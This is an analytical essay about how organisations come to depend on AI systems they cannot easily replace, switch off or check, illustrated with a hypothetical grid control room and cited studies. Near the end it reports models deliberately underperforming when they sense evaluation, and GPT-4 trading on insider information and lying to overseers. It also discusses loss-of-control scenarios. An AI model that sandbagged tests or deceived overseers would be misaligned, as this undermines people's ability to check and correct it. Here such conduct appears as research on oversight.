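In the invented control room, the AI system schedules the power stations and watches the lines for faults. It can cope with uncertainty in all three ways. It forecasts demand, keeps some generating capacity spare so that one failed plant does not cause a shortage, and draws up a new schedule when a plant does fail. To measure how much uncertainty the system handles, the company would have to record a year's disturbances, who dealt with each and how well. It would also need to compare the system with a simpler method, such as reusing the schedule from a similar day last year with a few corrections. If the simpler method does almost as well, the system handles less uncertainty than its reputation suggests. The comparison should include bad days, because a mild winter could hide the difference.

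An organisation can judge how substitutable a system is by estimating how much time and money it would take to hand the work to another system or a team of people, and how much performance would be lost. A trial is more reliable than staff opinion. The controllers could run the network by hand on a quiet day and during a simulated storm, while somebody records the cost and the mistakes. Scheduling and fault detection need separate trials, because a company may be able to replace one and not the other.

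To measure pervasiveness, the company would list everyone who uses the system's output. Besides the power stations, this might include repair crews planning their week and traders buying electricity for the next day. It should also note which of them could get the same information elsewhere. The list may be longer than managers expect, since a department can start relying on a forecast without asking anyone. But the Alberta team's results suggest that a long list matters less than how quickly the main work would suffer without the system.

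The company can measure the immediacy of scheduling by switching the system off in a simulator and timing how long the old schedule keeps supply and demand close enough. The immediacy of monitoring is harder to measure, because losing it has no effect until a fault occurs. Suppose faults occur independently, one every ten days on average. After the monitoring fails, the average wait for the next fault is ten days, but there is about a 10% chance that one occurs within the first day. A company that must not miss a single serious fault would therefore greatly underestimate the urgency of monitoring if it looked only at the average delay.

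High scores on every factor would show only dependence on the system, so the company must measure influence separately. One way is to have controllers write down their own plan before they see the system's schedule, then record which plan they use and which they think is better after seeing both. If they prefer their own plan but approve the system's anyway, the company should find out why, and whether this happens more often where the scores are high.

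It is also unclear what counts as the "department". The theory's subjects were groups of people who could ask for bigger budgets and refuse favours, but in the control room the work comes from software, the provider that updates it and the company's own staff who keep it running. The company should score all three together to measure how much it depends on the work, and separately to see who could withhold it. For example, only the provider might be able to repair the software, while only a local engineer might know which sensors give false readings.

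### The staff who handle the exceptions

Automation can also give more power to some of the people who remain. Crawford (1997) applied the theory to libraries and, according to Crawford's summary of the study, found that changes in library automation were associated with changes in the library's power, including its share of the institution's budget and its number of posts. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, offer a reason by comparing algorithms to the bureaucratic rules that Crozier studied. People who handle the cases an algorithm cannot settle gain discretion, meaning room to decide for themselves. As an organisation automates more, discretion becomes concentrated in the few tasks it could not automate.

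They illustrate this with three cases from other researchers' fieldwork. Judges in American criminal courts received computed scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending. They often ignored, manipulated or openly criticised the scores, and could do so because legal tradition had no settled place for such evidence and left its interpretation to them. In Los Angeles, an automated system ranked homeless people for housing from their answers to a standard survey. Nobody could easily override the ranking, but agencies recorded answers in different ways, and data collectors judged the same applicant differently, partly by the applicant's attitude, so an official who seemed only to fill in a form could affect who got a flat.

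The third case is online platforms that hand out small tasks and check the results automatically. The checks sometimes reject good work because it differs trivially from the expected answer, so workers trade advice through private channels about which answers will pass. These workers use a lot of judgement, but they have little power over the platform. Pääkkönen and colleagues describe the extra work as a burden the platform has shifted onto the workers.

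The older theory helps explain why discretion brings power to some people and only trouble to others. A court cannot easily do without its judge, and the judge's decision takes effect at once. A platform can usually replace one worker with another, and is barely affected when one leaves. The housing officials are somewhere in between. They have considerable power over applicants but probably much less over the agency that employs them. So staff who handle what a machine cannot become powerful only if they are also central and hard to replace. Pääkkönen and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate an argument, so their essay does not show how often automation strengthens staff.

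They also assume that the machine is inflexible. They had in mind classifiers and rule-based systems, which can be retrained later but cannot reconsider a case when it has some new feature. Agents built on language models can interpret an unusual request and try another method, so they may deal with many exceptions that once went to a person. Any exceptions that remain may be fewer and stranger, and staff will not necessarily be able to handle them just because the machine could not.

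In the control room, discretion could end up with people whose place on the organisation chart doesn't suggest it. Staff at a power station report how much their plant can produce tomorrow, and the schedule depends on their honesty. The engineer who maintains the sensors influences which alarms appear. A controller who can still balance the network by hand could become very hard to refuse, because the company used to have a whole team who could do it and may now have only one person.

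## What makes an AI system hard to replace

An operator that wants to stop using an AI system can give the work to another AI system or to people. It can lose one of these alternatives and still have the other. The electricity company in the hypothetical control room might find several rival products but have nobody left who can balance the network by hand, or it might still have all its schedulers but find that no rival product works with its equipment. The company needs only one good alternative, ready in time, to be able to stop using its current system.

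### Another AI system

Models, the trained programs at the core of AI systems, do not stay ahead of their rivals for long. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 42 standard tests into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, reports in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model has led for as long since. According to the group's count, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

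Open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, trail the best models by about four months. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a four-month lag is a little under five points, about the gap between OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and o3 (April 2025). If the best model could do a company's work a year ago, an open model can probably do it now, and no provider can withdraw a copy that the company runs itself.

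But the leading model changes more often than the leading supplier, because a company can beat its own record. OpenAI made four of the first five models in Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A general index is also a poor guide to performance on a narrow job. The top-scoring model might be worse than an older one at reading a particular grid's alarm codes.

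An operator would also have to replace more than the model. The control-room system reads thousands of sensors, some in odd formats, and sends instructions that the power stations' equipment must accept. Engineers would have to rebuild these connections for a new product, along with its access rights and its link to the alarm panel. Any department that used the old system's forecasts would need the new ones in a format its software could read.

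Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, include this effect in a theoretical model of how organisations assign tasks. They score each system by

U = q/c + ηm

where q is the quality of its work, c its cost, m how well it fits everything around it, and η how much that fit matters. Tasks flow towards the system with the highest score, and each task it does improves its fit. For example, suppose the company's present scheduler scores 5 for quality over cost and 3 for fit, which makes 8. A rival that scores 7 for quality over cost but has no fit yet will lose, although it is the better product. After another year of use the present scheduler's fit may have risen to 4, and the rival will then need more than 9.

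Shu and Wei have no data on the size of the fit term. In their equation, a sufficiently better rival can overcome this advantage, and rivals in this market improve quickly. AI tools that write software may also make the connections easier to rebuild. Integration therefore protects a system best when quality is no longer improving much or the operator has no use for further improvement.

The current system may also have learnt things about the job that nobody wrote down elsewhere. Controllers have corrected it hundreds of times over the years, and it has stored notes, for example that one sensor gives false alarms in frost. If the notes are in a file that the company owns, a rival product can read them. If the provider keeps them on its own servers, or has used the corrections to retrain its model, the company may have no way to extract them. Its next system would then have to go through a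 winter of false alarms to learn the same thing about the sensor.

Retesting may take longer than any of this. Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that a new fault detector misses fewer than one serious fault in a hundred. Even a perfect detector would need to be tested on about 300 faults, because one that misses one in a hundred has a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a serious fault occurs every ten days, that takes more than eight years. The company can shorten the trial by replaying recorded faults, if it kept the records and future faults resemble old ones.

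The system already in place may have a track record that a rival cannot quickly match. That record is less useful if the provider keeps updating the system, because it reflects how earlier versions performed. A company that retests the system after every update already has most of what it would need to test a competitor's.

People can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. The protesters wanted something other than the kind of ability that benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives the first version of GPT-4o a score of 128, against 147 for o3, which OpenAI had released four months before the protests.

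OpenAI nevertheless retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT early in 2026, so the users' attachment delayed its replacement by about half a year. In Emerson's terms, OpenAI gave way because it depended on its subscribers, and the model did not have to do anything. Controllers could become attached to a system for more practical reasons. If they have learnt which of its alarms to take seriously, replacing it will make that knowledge useless, and they may well resist.

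A second AI system is also a weak substitute if it fails where the first one does. Two fault detectors that each miss one fault in 100 will both miss only about one in 10,000 if their misses are unrelated, but one in 100 if they miss exactly the same faults. Products from different providers might fail in the same cases because they use the same underlying model or were trained on much the same data. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) suggest in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated when essential institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure, but they do not measure how often this happens.

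An operator can therefore often replace a particular model, though how hard this is depends mostly on what the operator has built around it. But each of the 17 changes on the index replaced one leading AI model with another, so the count is not evidence that an operator could manage without AI. A company that changes suppliers every year could still become more dependent on AI with each change.

### Going back to people

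A company can lose the people who could take over from an AI system even if none of them forgets how to do the job. If an electricity company has twelve schedulers and two retire each year without successors, it has none after six years. It could hire schedulers from other electricity companies, unless those companies have let theirs go too. It could train new ones, but that is slow and requires someone who still knows the job. How easily people could replace the system therefore depends partly on what the rest of the industry does.

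The loss can go unnoticed for years. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to AI. It cites a warning from Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed the method, that controls on a process often decay while nothing goes wrong. Organisations become complacent, and as the process changes, people's understanding of it falls out of date. A manual procedure from five years ago may still be in the company's handbook even though the grid it describes no longer exists.

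Medicine provides the best-known evidence on whether experts who stay in their jobs keep their skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined four Polish centres that had introduced such software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the study compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those they did without AI in the three months after.

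The study covered 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software. Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had recorded.

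Six points is a large change for three months, but the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the patients may have differed between the two periods and the season or a longer trend might explain some of the fall. The review found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither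 group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

The trial also has weaknesses. Some inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and one did only 14. Polyps of a certain size are also a less reliable measure than adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, so they make a large lasting loss unlikely but don't rule out a small one. These doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

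The two studies need not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and fade some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital can give its doctors several months to recover. Such a slow recovery would help the electricity company much less, because its controllers would have to balance the grid within minutes of switching the system off.

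New staff, by contrast, may never learn the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, they had 52 software engineers learn Trio, a programming library for handling several tasks at once. They randomly chose which engineers could use an AI assistant and which had to write the code by hand, then quizzed everyone.

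Anthropic, the AI company that sponsored the research, reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). It was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code does not work. People who have to take over from a failing system need this skill most. AI also saved little time. The engineers who had it took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

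The experiment was small and, according to The Decoder, covered a single one-hour task with a chat-based assistant. Engineers who asked the assistant for explanations, or only about concepts, could still learn well. The Decoder adds that AI agents, which need less human involvement, might make the effect worse, but the experiment did not test them. The experiment also measured how well people learnt something new, so it cannot show that experienced engineers forget what they know. In Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, however, some of the company's employees say they fear losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code.

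*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also suggests that the effect depends on how people use AI. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who requested help did worse in the last phase, and people requested it more often when they had to give up less to get it. But participants chose whether to ask, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people who asked.

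*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, between 2018 and 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions, the ICPC and the IOI. A likely explanation is that people who must perform without AI use it to support their practice, while others use it instead of practising. If so, an operator could help its staff retain more of their skill by regularly testing them without the system.

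Nobody yet knows how much skill people lose across whole occupations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that the largest records of AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of learning, while the experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. None of the studies above tested people who run power grids or other critical infrastructure, so an operator has to let its staff try taking over to find out whether they could.

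Some work may also have become too fast for people. Suppose the old schedulers sent instructions once an hour, while the AI system sends them every few seconds, and the company has since connected ten thousand home batteries that need instructions at that pace. The old team could not run this grid even if every member came back. Barrett and colleagues point out that people in charge of an AI system that acts much faster than they do may have to predict its actions, because they cannot react in time. Their predictions may be poor.

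People can still replace an AI system if a slower way of working is good enough. The schedulers could disconnect the batteries, keep more power stations on standby and accept higher fuel costs. They would not match the AI system, but customers would still have electricity. This works only if the company has kept the extra power stations and can still operate the equipment without the AI. A company that has sold its spare plants because the AI made them unnecessary would have to buy them back first.

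### How much trouble an operator should tolerate

The cost of replacing a system sets a limit on how badly it can behave before an operator has a financial reason to get rid of it. Suppose that replacing the control-room system would cost the company 70 million once, including the integration, the testing and a period of poor schedules while the new system settles in. The present system does something unwanted that costs the company x million at the end of every year, and a replacement would stop this for good. The company discounts money at 10% a year, so 1.1 million next year is worth 1 million to it today. The whole series of future losses is then worth

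x/1.1 + x/1.1² + x/1.1³ + ... = x/0.10 = 10x

If replacing an AI system would cost 70 million and the company's discount rate is 10%, the company loses less by keeping the system as long as its unwanted behaviour costs less than 7 million a year. A ready fallback that cuts the replacement cost to 15 million lowers that limit to 1.5 million a year. In general, the limit is the replacement cost multiplied by the discount rate, and it equals the interest the company saves by putting off the expense for a year.

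The limit can be much higher under other assumptions. If a rival system shared half of the current system's faults, switching would remove only half of the loss, and the company should tolerate up to 14 million a year. If the company planned to close the control room in five years anyway, a replacement would prevent only five years of losses. Those losses are worth about 3.8 times the yearly loss in today's money, so the limit would be about 18.5 million a year.

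Rapid progress in AI can also raise the limit. Suppose the company expects better tools to cut the replacement cost from 70 million now to 50 million next year. Waiting a year would save it 20 million on the price and 7 million in interest, so it should put up with up to 27 million of trouble in the meantime. If prices keep falling, it may have good reason to wait again the year after. Operators may therefore keep a system they dislike even as progress gives them more alternatives.

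These figures set an upper limit on the leverage someone could have over the company, but they don't show that anyone uses it. A provider that knew the company's costs could take nearly 7 million a year, through higher fees or worse service, before the company had a financial reason to leave. But the loss might equally come from a software error that benefits nobody. The company might also leave earlier, out of anger or because a regulator insisted, or it might get the fault repaired by credibly threatening to leave.

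The calculation also holds only if the company notices the loss and can put a price on it. To keep a fallback, the company has to pay for drills or a second supplier every year, whether or not the system misbehaves. In a year without problems, the fallback looks like waste, and a manager under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut it.

### Why operators leave systems on

Switching a system off for a day is a much smaller step than replacing it, but operators may decline to do even that. Barrett and colleagues count this as one way people can lose control of an AI system. The people in charge know they should take the system offline, and are able to, but are unwilling because they depend on it. They may need it to earn revenue or to keep an essential service running. Powerful investors may oppose a shutdown, and managers who staked their reputations on the system may be slow to admit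 that anything is wrong.

An operator can have good reason to leave a system on even when it suspects a failure. Suppose the controllers suspect that the system has begun to miss faults. Switching it off for a day would cost 2 million, while leaving it on would cost 100 million if they are right and nothing if they are wrong. They should switch it off only if they think the chance that they are right is above 2%. If a practised manual procedure cut the cost of a day's stop to 200,000, they should switch it off if the chance is above 0.2%. In this example, heavy dependence on the system makes the threshold for switching it off ten times as high, although the controllers have the same right to do so in both cases.

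Personal blame can further raise the threshold for switching the system off. If a controller switches it off and part of the region loses power, everyone knows who made the decision, but if the controller leaves it on and it fails, people may blame the provider, the managers or bad luck. A company that wants its controllers to use the off switch would have to promise not to punish them for false alarms, and keep that promise even when a false alarm is expensive.

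Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an off switch is enough only if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop those components without creating a greater hazard. A grid control room could easily fail the last condition, because a grid without a schedule soon becomes dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that formal authority becomes hard to use without a workable alternative. They think this can be avoided with independent fallbacks, tested procedures for the transition, and people who still have the expertise.

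Automatic limits can help when a system acts too fast for people to stop it in time. Sienicki and Sienicki note that these limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem. But something still has to take over once the limits have stopped the system.

Both papers describe how operators could become unwilling to shut a system down, but neither counts actual cases. Outsiders would find such cases hard to count, since an operator that keeps a system on may simply have judged it safe. Records of staff requests for a shutdown, including who refused them and the reasons they gave, would be better evidence.

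### Whether competition deepens dependence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper about AI and national security, argues that dependence on AI reinforces itself. A company that refuses to let AI guide its decisions falls behind competitors that accept it, so it gives in. Once AI speeds up business, people can keep up only by using more AI. The systems begin with emails and routine administration, then supervise departments and manage supply chains too complex for any human. Meanwhile, people lose the skills to take over, and shutting the systems down becomes more disruptive. Each step looks sensible because it saves time or money, so people hand over control without ever deciding to.

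Shu and Wei describe a similar pressure on companies. Human review of decisions takes effort and causes delay, and companies under competition try to reduce both, which AI lets them do. This can remove both the check on an AI system and its possible replacements, because the people who review the system's work are often the ones who could take over from it.

The argument is strongest where falling behind is ruinous and a fallback is expensive. It is weaker for the electricity company, which may have no competitor in its region and so could keep its schedulers without losing customers. However, a regulator that forced its prices down every year might put it under much the same pressure. Competition can also give companies some reason to pay for a fallback, since a bank that stays open when its rivals' AI systems fail will win some of their customers. Bankers are likely to underrate this benefit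 if failures are rare, because the savings from cutting staff appear in every year's accounts.

The loop also requires human skills to decline faster than operators act to preserve them. The colonoscopy studies conflict on whether experts lose skill at all, and the Codeforces results suggest that some people keep improving while they use AI. But the loop could run without anyone forgetting skills, if companies stop employing people to do the work. Hendrycks and colleagues support their account with reasoning about incentives and do not test it on data from companies.

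Dependence on AI systems does not by itself show that the systems have effective control, although some writers conclude that they do. The same writers compare this dependence to reliance on electricity. Society cannot shut down its power grids without immense harm, yet the grids do not control society. The companies that run the grids may gain influence from this dependence, and governments regulate them partly for that reason. To show that AI systems themselves gain control, one would also have to show that they do their work in ways that serve goals of their own.

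People may be unable to stop relying on AI one at a time, even if no AI system has any goals. A company that kept the staff who did the work before AI would bear the cost alone, while a rule that made all its competitors keep theirs would put none of them at a disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government which removed AI from its military would endanger its own security, because an opponent that kept it would have the stronger force. A shared rule is much harder to apply here because no regulator can make both sides keep a slower alternative, and each would have to trust the other to use it.

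## When operators cannot check the system's work

A company that could quickly replace its AI system may still have little control over what the system does if its controllers cannot tell a good schedule from a bad one. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) models this problem for bosses and employees. It starts from Weber's observation that officials can have substantial control over a bureaucracy they do not own.

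### A model of formal and real authority

A superior and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects, which all look alike at first. At least one project would do real harm, so neither wants to pick at random. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Either can raise their own probability by investigating harder, but the extra effort is a burden. The subordinate then makes a recommendation and the superior decides.

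A superior who knows how the projects compare picks the one she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. If neither of them knows, they do nothing. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends the project he prefers, and she accepts because she has no better alternative. His choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that she knows and e is the probability that he does. In these cases he has real authority, although she could overrule him at any time.

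She accepts only if their interests overlap enough. Let B be what her favourite project is worth to her, and α the fraction of B that she can expect from his favourite. Before she subtracts the cost of investigating, her expected gain is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

She accepts whenever α is above zero, because her only other option is to do nothing. A fallback would make her more demanding. Suppose the best schedule for the grid is worth 100 and the controllers can draw up one worth 80 by hand. They should then refuse to approve schedules unseen if they expect those schedules to average less than 80. If nobody can draw up a schedule by hand, they will approve almost anything that is better than a blackout.

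A competent subordinate also gives the superior less reason to check. In the model, she investigates until the benefit of a little more effort, (1 − αe)B, equals the burden of making it. If α is 0.95 and e rises from 0.70 to 0.98, that benefit falls by about four-fifths, from 0.34B to 0.07B. Operators who are neither lazy nor complacent can therefore have good reason to check a reliable system less.

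### Ten thousand decisions a day

Suppose the control-room system makes 10,000 decisions a day about how much each power station or battery should supply, and the controllers have time to examine 600 of them. If examining a decision always reveals the best choice, E is 0.06. If e is 0.98, the system's choice prevails with probability 0.94 × 0.98, or about 92%. The controllers settle 600 decisions, the system settles about 9,212, and nobody knows the best choice in the other 188.

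If the number of decisions doubles and the staff stay the same, E falls to 0.03 and the system's share rises to 95%. If the company instead doubles the staff, they can examine 1,200 of the 10,000 decisions, but the system's share is still 86%. To bring the share below half, they would have to examine about 4,900 decisions a day, roughly eight times as many as now.

The 92% measures whose choice prevails, and the company may lose very little when the system's does. If α is 0.99, the company loses 1% of the possible value on each decision it accepts unseen. Over 9,212 equally important decisions, this adds up to the full value of about 92 decisions. The figure also understates how much control the controllers have if they can pick out the 600 decisions that matter most.

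Operators can learn something about the decisions they do not examine by checking even a small random sample. A fault that affects 1% of decisions will appear about six times in a sample of 600. But if only one decision in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, a sample that size has about a 6% chance of including one. Sampling also works only if the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which language models detected that researchers were evaluating them, and others in which models deliberately underperformed on such tests.

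### Where the model does not fit an AI system

Aghion and Tirole found that overload can benefit a firm. A boss with too many subordinates cannot often overrule them, so each has more reason to investigate and propose something good. In their model, the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded. Scheduling software works the same way however busy the controllers are, so checking it more does not make its proposals worse. An operator should therefore check an AI system more than the model would recommend for an equally able employee.

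The model also assumes that a subordinate who does not know the answer will admit it, since a bad project could hurt him too. AI systems often make a recommendation even when they do not know the answer. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong. In the control room, the 188 decisions where the system does not know the answer might therefore look like the rest. The system would then decide all 9,400 cases that the controllers do not examine, and it would be guessing in 188 of them.

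Also, the superior in the model knows either everything or nothing, while a controller may only half understand a schedule and believe she understands it fully. If half of the examinations would miss a flaw, E is closer to 0.03 than 0.06.

Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior who has not investigated a subordinate's projects can still refuse them all until the subordinate rules out the harmful ones with evidence she can verify. For example, controllers could reject any schedule that fails a separate calculation of whether it overloads a line. They would not know whether the schedule was the best one, but they could rule out overloads. This works only for properties that are easy to verify. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of work that is easy to check, and open-ended research as an example of work that is not.

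A subordinate may not want to make checking easier. Let β be the fraction of his own benefit that he still gets when the superior chooses her favourite project. In the model, he gains from helping her investigate only if β is greater than e. If the subordinate is the provider of the control-room system and e is 0.98, the provider would gain from making the system easier to check only if its interests matched the company's almost perfectly. The model leaves out competition, though, and a provider might win customers by selling a system they can check.

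Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes that operators take a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independent method, rather than simply accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. They give the AI more weight as evidence of its reliability improves. If the AI recommends that a plant produce 500 megawatts, the other method recommends 400 and the AI's weight is 0.7, the plant produces 470. In Dixon's simulations, adjusting the weight worked best except when the AI was persistently poor. In that case, a simpler rule that stayed closer to the independent method did better. But an operator who cannot check an AI system often has no independent method to average it with.

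### Too much to review

Human review can become less important even as people do more of it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

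The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while people continued to approve about half of all pull requests without comment. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

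If these percentages start from the same baseline as the growth in volume, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E fell even though the staff checked more pull requests.

He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This suggests that much of the lost human review was unnecessary, or that AI reviewers replaced it well. But these measures can miss serious incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had unusually generous access to AI tools and could often undo a bad change, whereas a grid operator cannot undo a blackout.

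Companies that build AI have the same problem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They found that as leading open-source AI projects produced more code, people wrote fewer review comments per line. Fewer comments could mean better code, but they also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

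A senior engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) compared generative AI to "a genius junior engineer" who needs constant validation. A company can validate the work of one such engineer, but probably not of a thousand.

### Too little time

Urgent decisions also get less scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can delay the subordinate's project while she looks for a better one, but earns nothing until she starts. Suppose she finds the best project at a steady rate of h per minute and the decision stays useful for T minutes. If interest is negligible, she should look for a better project only if

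hT > α/(1 − α)

For α = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9. If the controllers need ten minutes on average to find the best schedule, h is 0.1, so checking is worthwhile only if the schedule will stay in use for more than 90 minutes. They should approve a 15-minute schedule without checking it. The threshold is lower if the old schedule can keep running while they check, because they then lose less by waiting.

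### Too much trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice too readily, even when one's own evidence contradicts it. It can be hard to distinguish from sensible trust. Suppose every decision has two possible answers, the system is right 98% of the time, and a controller working alone is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 11.6% of decisions, and the system will be right in about 84% of those disagreements. A controller who has to choose at once should therefore accept the system's answer.

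But if she always defers to the system, her examinations are useless as a check. In 600 decisions, the system would make 12 errors. She would disagree with about 11 of them but still let them all through. She would do better to look again whenever she disagrees, if she has the time.

Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and showed less automation bias. The study long predates language models, and the effect may depend on what people have to answer for. If a company asks its controllers to explain every override but never an approval, accountability could make them defer to the system more.

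Dixon cites research showing that people may rely on algorithms too much, or too little after seeing them make mistakes. The controllers might reject good schedules for weeks after one embarrassing one, or stop checking them after a quiet year. Tomašev and colleagues also describe the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for a gap in experience or rank so large that junior people do not voice their concerns. Controllers could be similarly reluctant to question a system with a much better record than their own.

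The unexplained approvals at He and colleagues' company might reflect automation bias, but they could just as well come from lack of time. To find out which, an operator could plant known errors in the system's output and give some reviewers more time than others. If reviewers with plenty of time still approve the errors, lack of time is not the main cause.

### Who chooses what the controllers see

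If the AI system chooses which 600 decisions the controllers examine, and picks those it rates as least certain, the controllers will rarely see its confident mistakes. Some software developers already use AI to direct their attention when they review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 25% of respondents used AI to decide which changes to concentrate on, and 13% used it to choose between whole pull requests.

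A system can also narrow the options that operators see. Suppose it offers the controllers three schedules: one is cheap, one costs twice as much, and one would leave a town without power. They choose the cheap one, and the records show that people made the decision. A fourth schedule would have cost slightly more and left time to repair a worn line, but they never saw it. The omission need not have been deliberate, because a program that ranks schedules by cost alone could have dropped it.

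Controllers also learn little from examining a decision if their evidence comes from the system that made it. Suppose the system's demand forecast is 5% too low. Its schedule will match the forecast, and a controller who compares the two will find nothing wrong. She needs a separate forecast, or at least the meter readings from similar days. In the same survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. This can improve a review, but if the AI that explains a change misunderstands it in the same way as the AI that wrote it, the reviewer may approve the mistake more confidently.

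### How a financial authority could lose control

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes how even a cautious public authority could come to depend on an AI system it cannot check. The authority first uses the AI for routine supervision, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm. The AI does this well and costs little, so managers give it harder work. They may allow it only to advise, but their staff cannot follow how it represents the financial system. It presents them with one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous, and they take the sensible one. Eventually the AI effectively makes the decisions, the authority cannot supervise the markets without it, and switching it off seems too dangerous.

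The growth of trust is plausible, given how quickly AI took over reviewing at He and colleagues' company. But an AI's record in routine work is poor evidence of how it will perform in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann note that a typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, and that each crisis differs in its details. An AI could detect fraud successfully for a decade and still give terrible advice in a bank run. An authority that judged its AI separately on each kind of task would have less reason to trust it in a crisis.

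An AI system could also sway decisions by how it frames the choices, which is a danger, though human advisers do this too, as Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge. A minister can ask for a third option or consult someone else. In the worst crises, political leaders, central bankers, courts and banks all take part, each with different information and interests, and one adviser would find it hard to control all of them.

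Outside review fails if the reviewers get their analysis from the same source as the people they review. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a few large vendors to serve both banks and their regulators. If a bank breaks a rule on its AI's recommendation, a regulator using the same AI may see nothing wrong. This is the most convincing part of their argument because it requires only a shared mistake, not an AI with aims of its own.

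Their weakest claim is that, "in a sense", AI "optimises to become irreplaceable". They offer no evidence that any system does this. They cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. It traded on the tip and lied about it to its overseers. This is a good reason not to rely on a system's own account of what it did, but not evidence that the system acted to make anyone depend on it. An authority could become just as dependent simply by letting the people who used to do the work leave.

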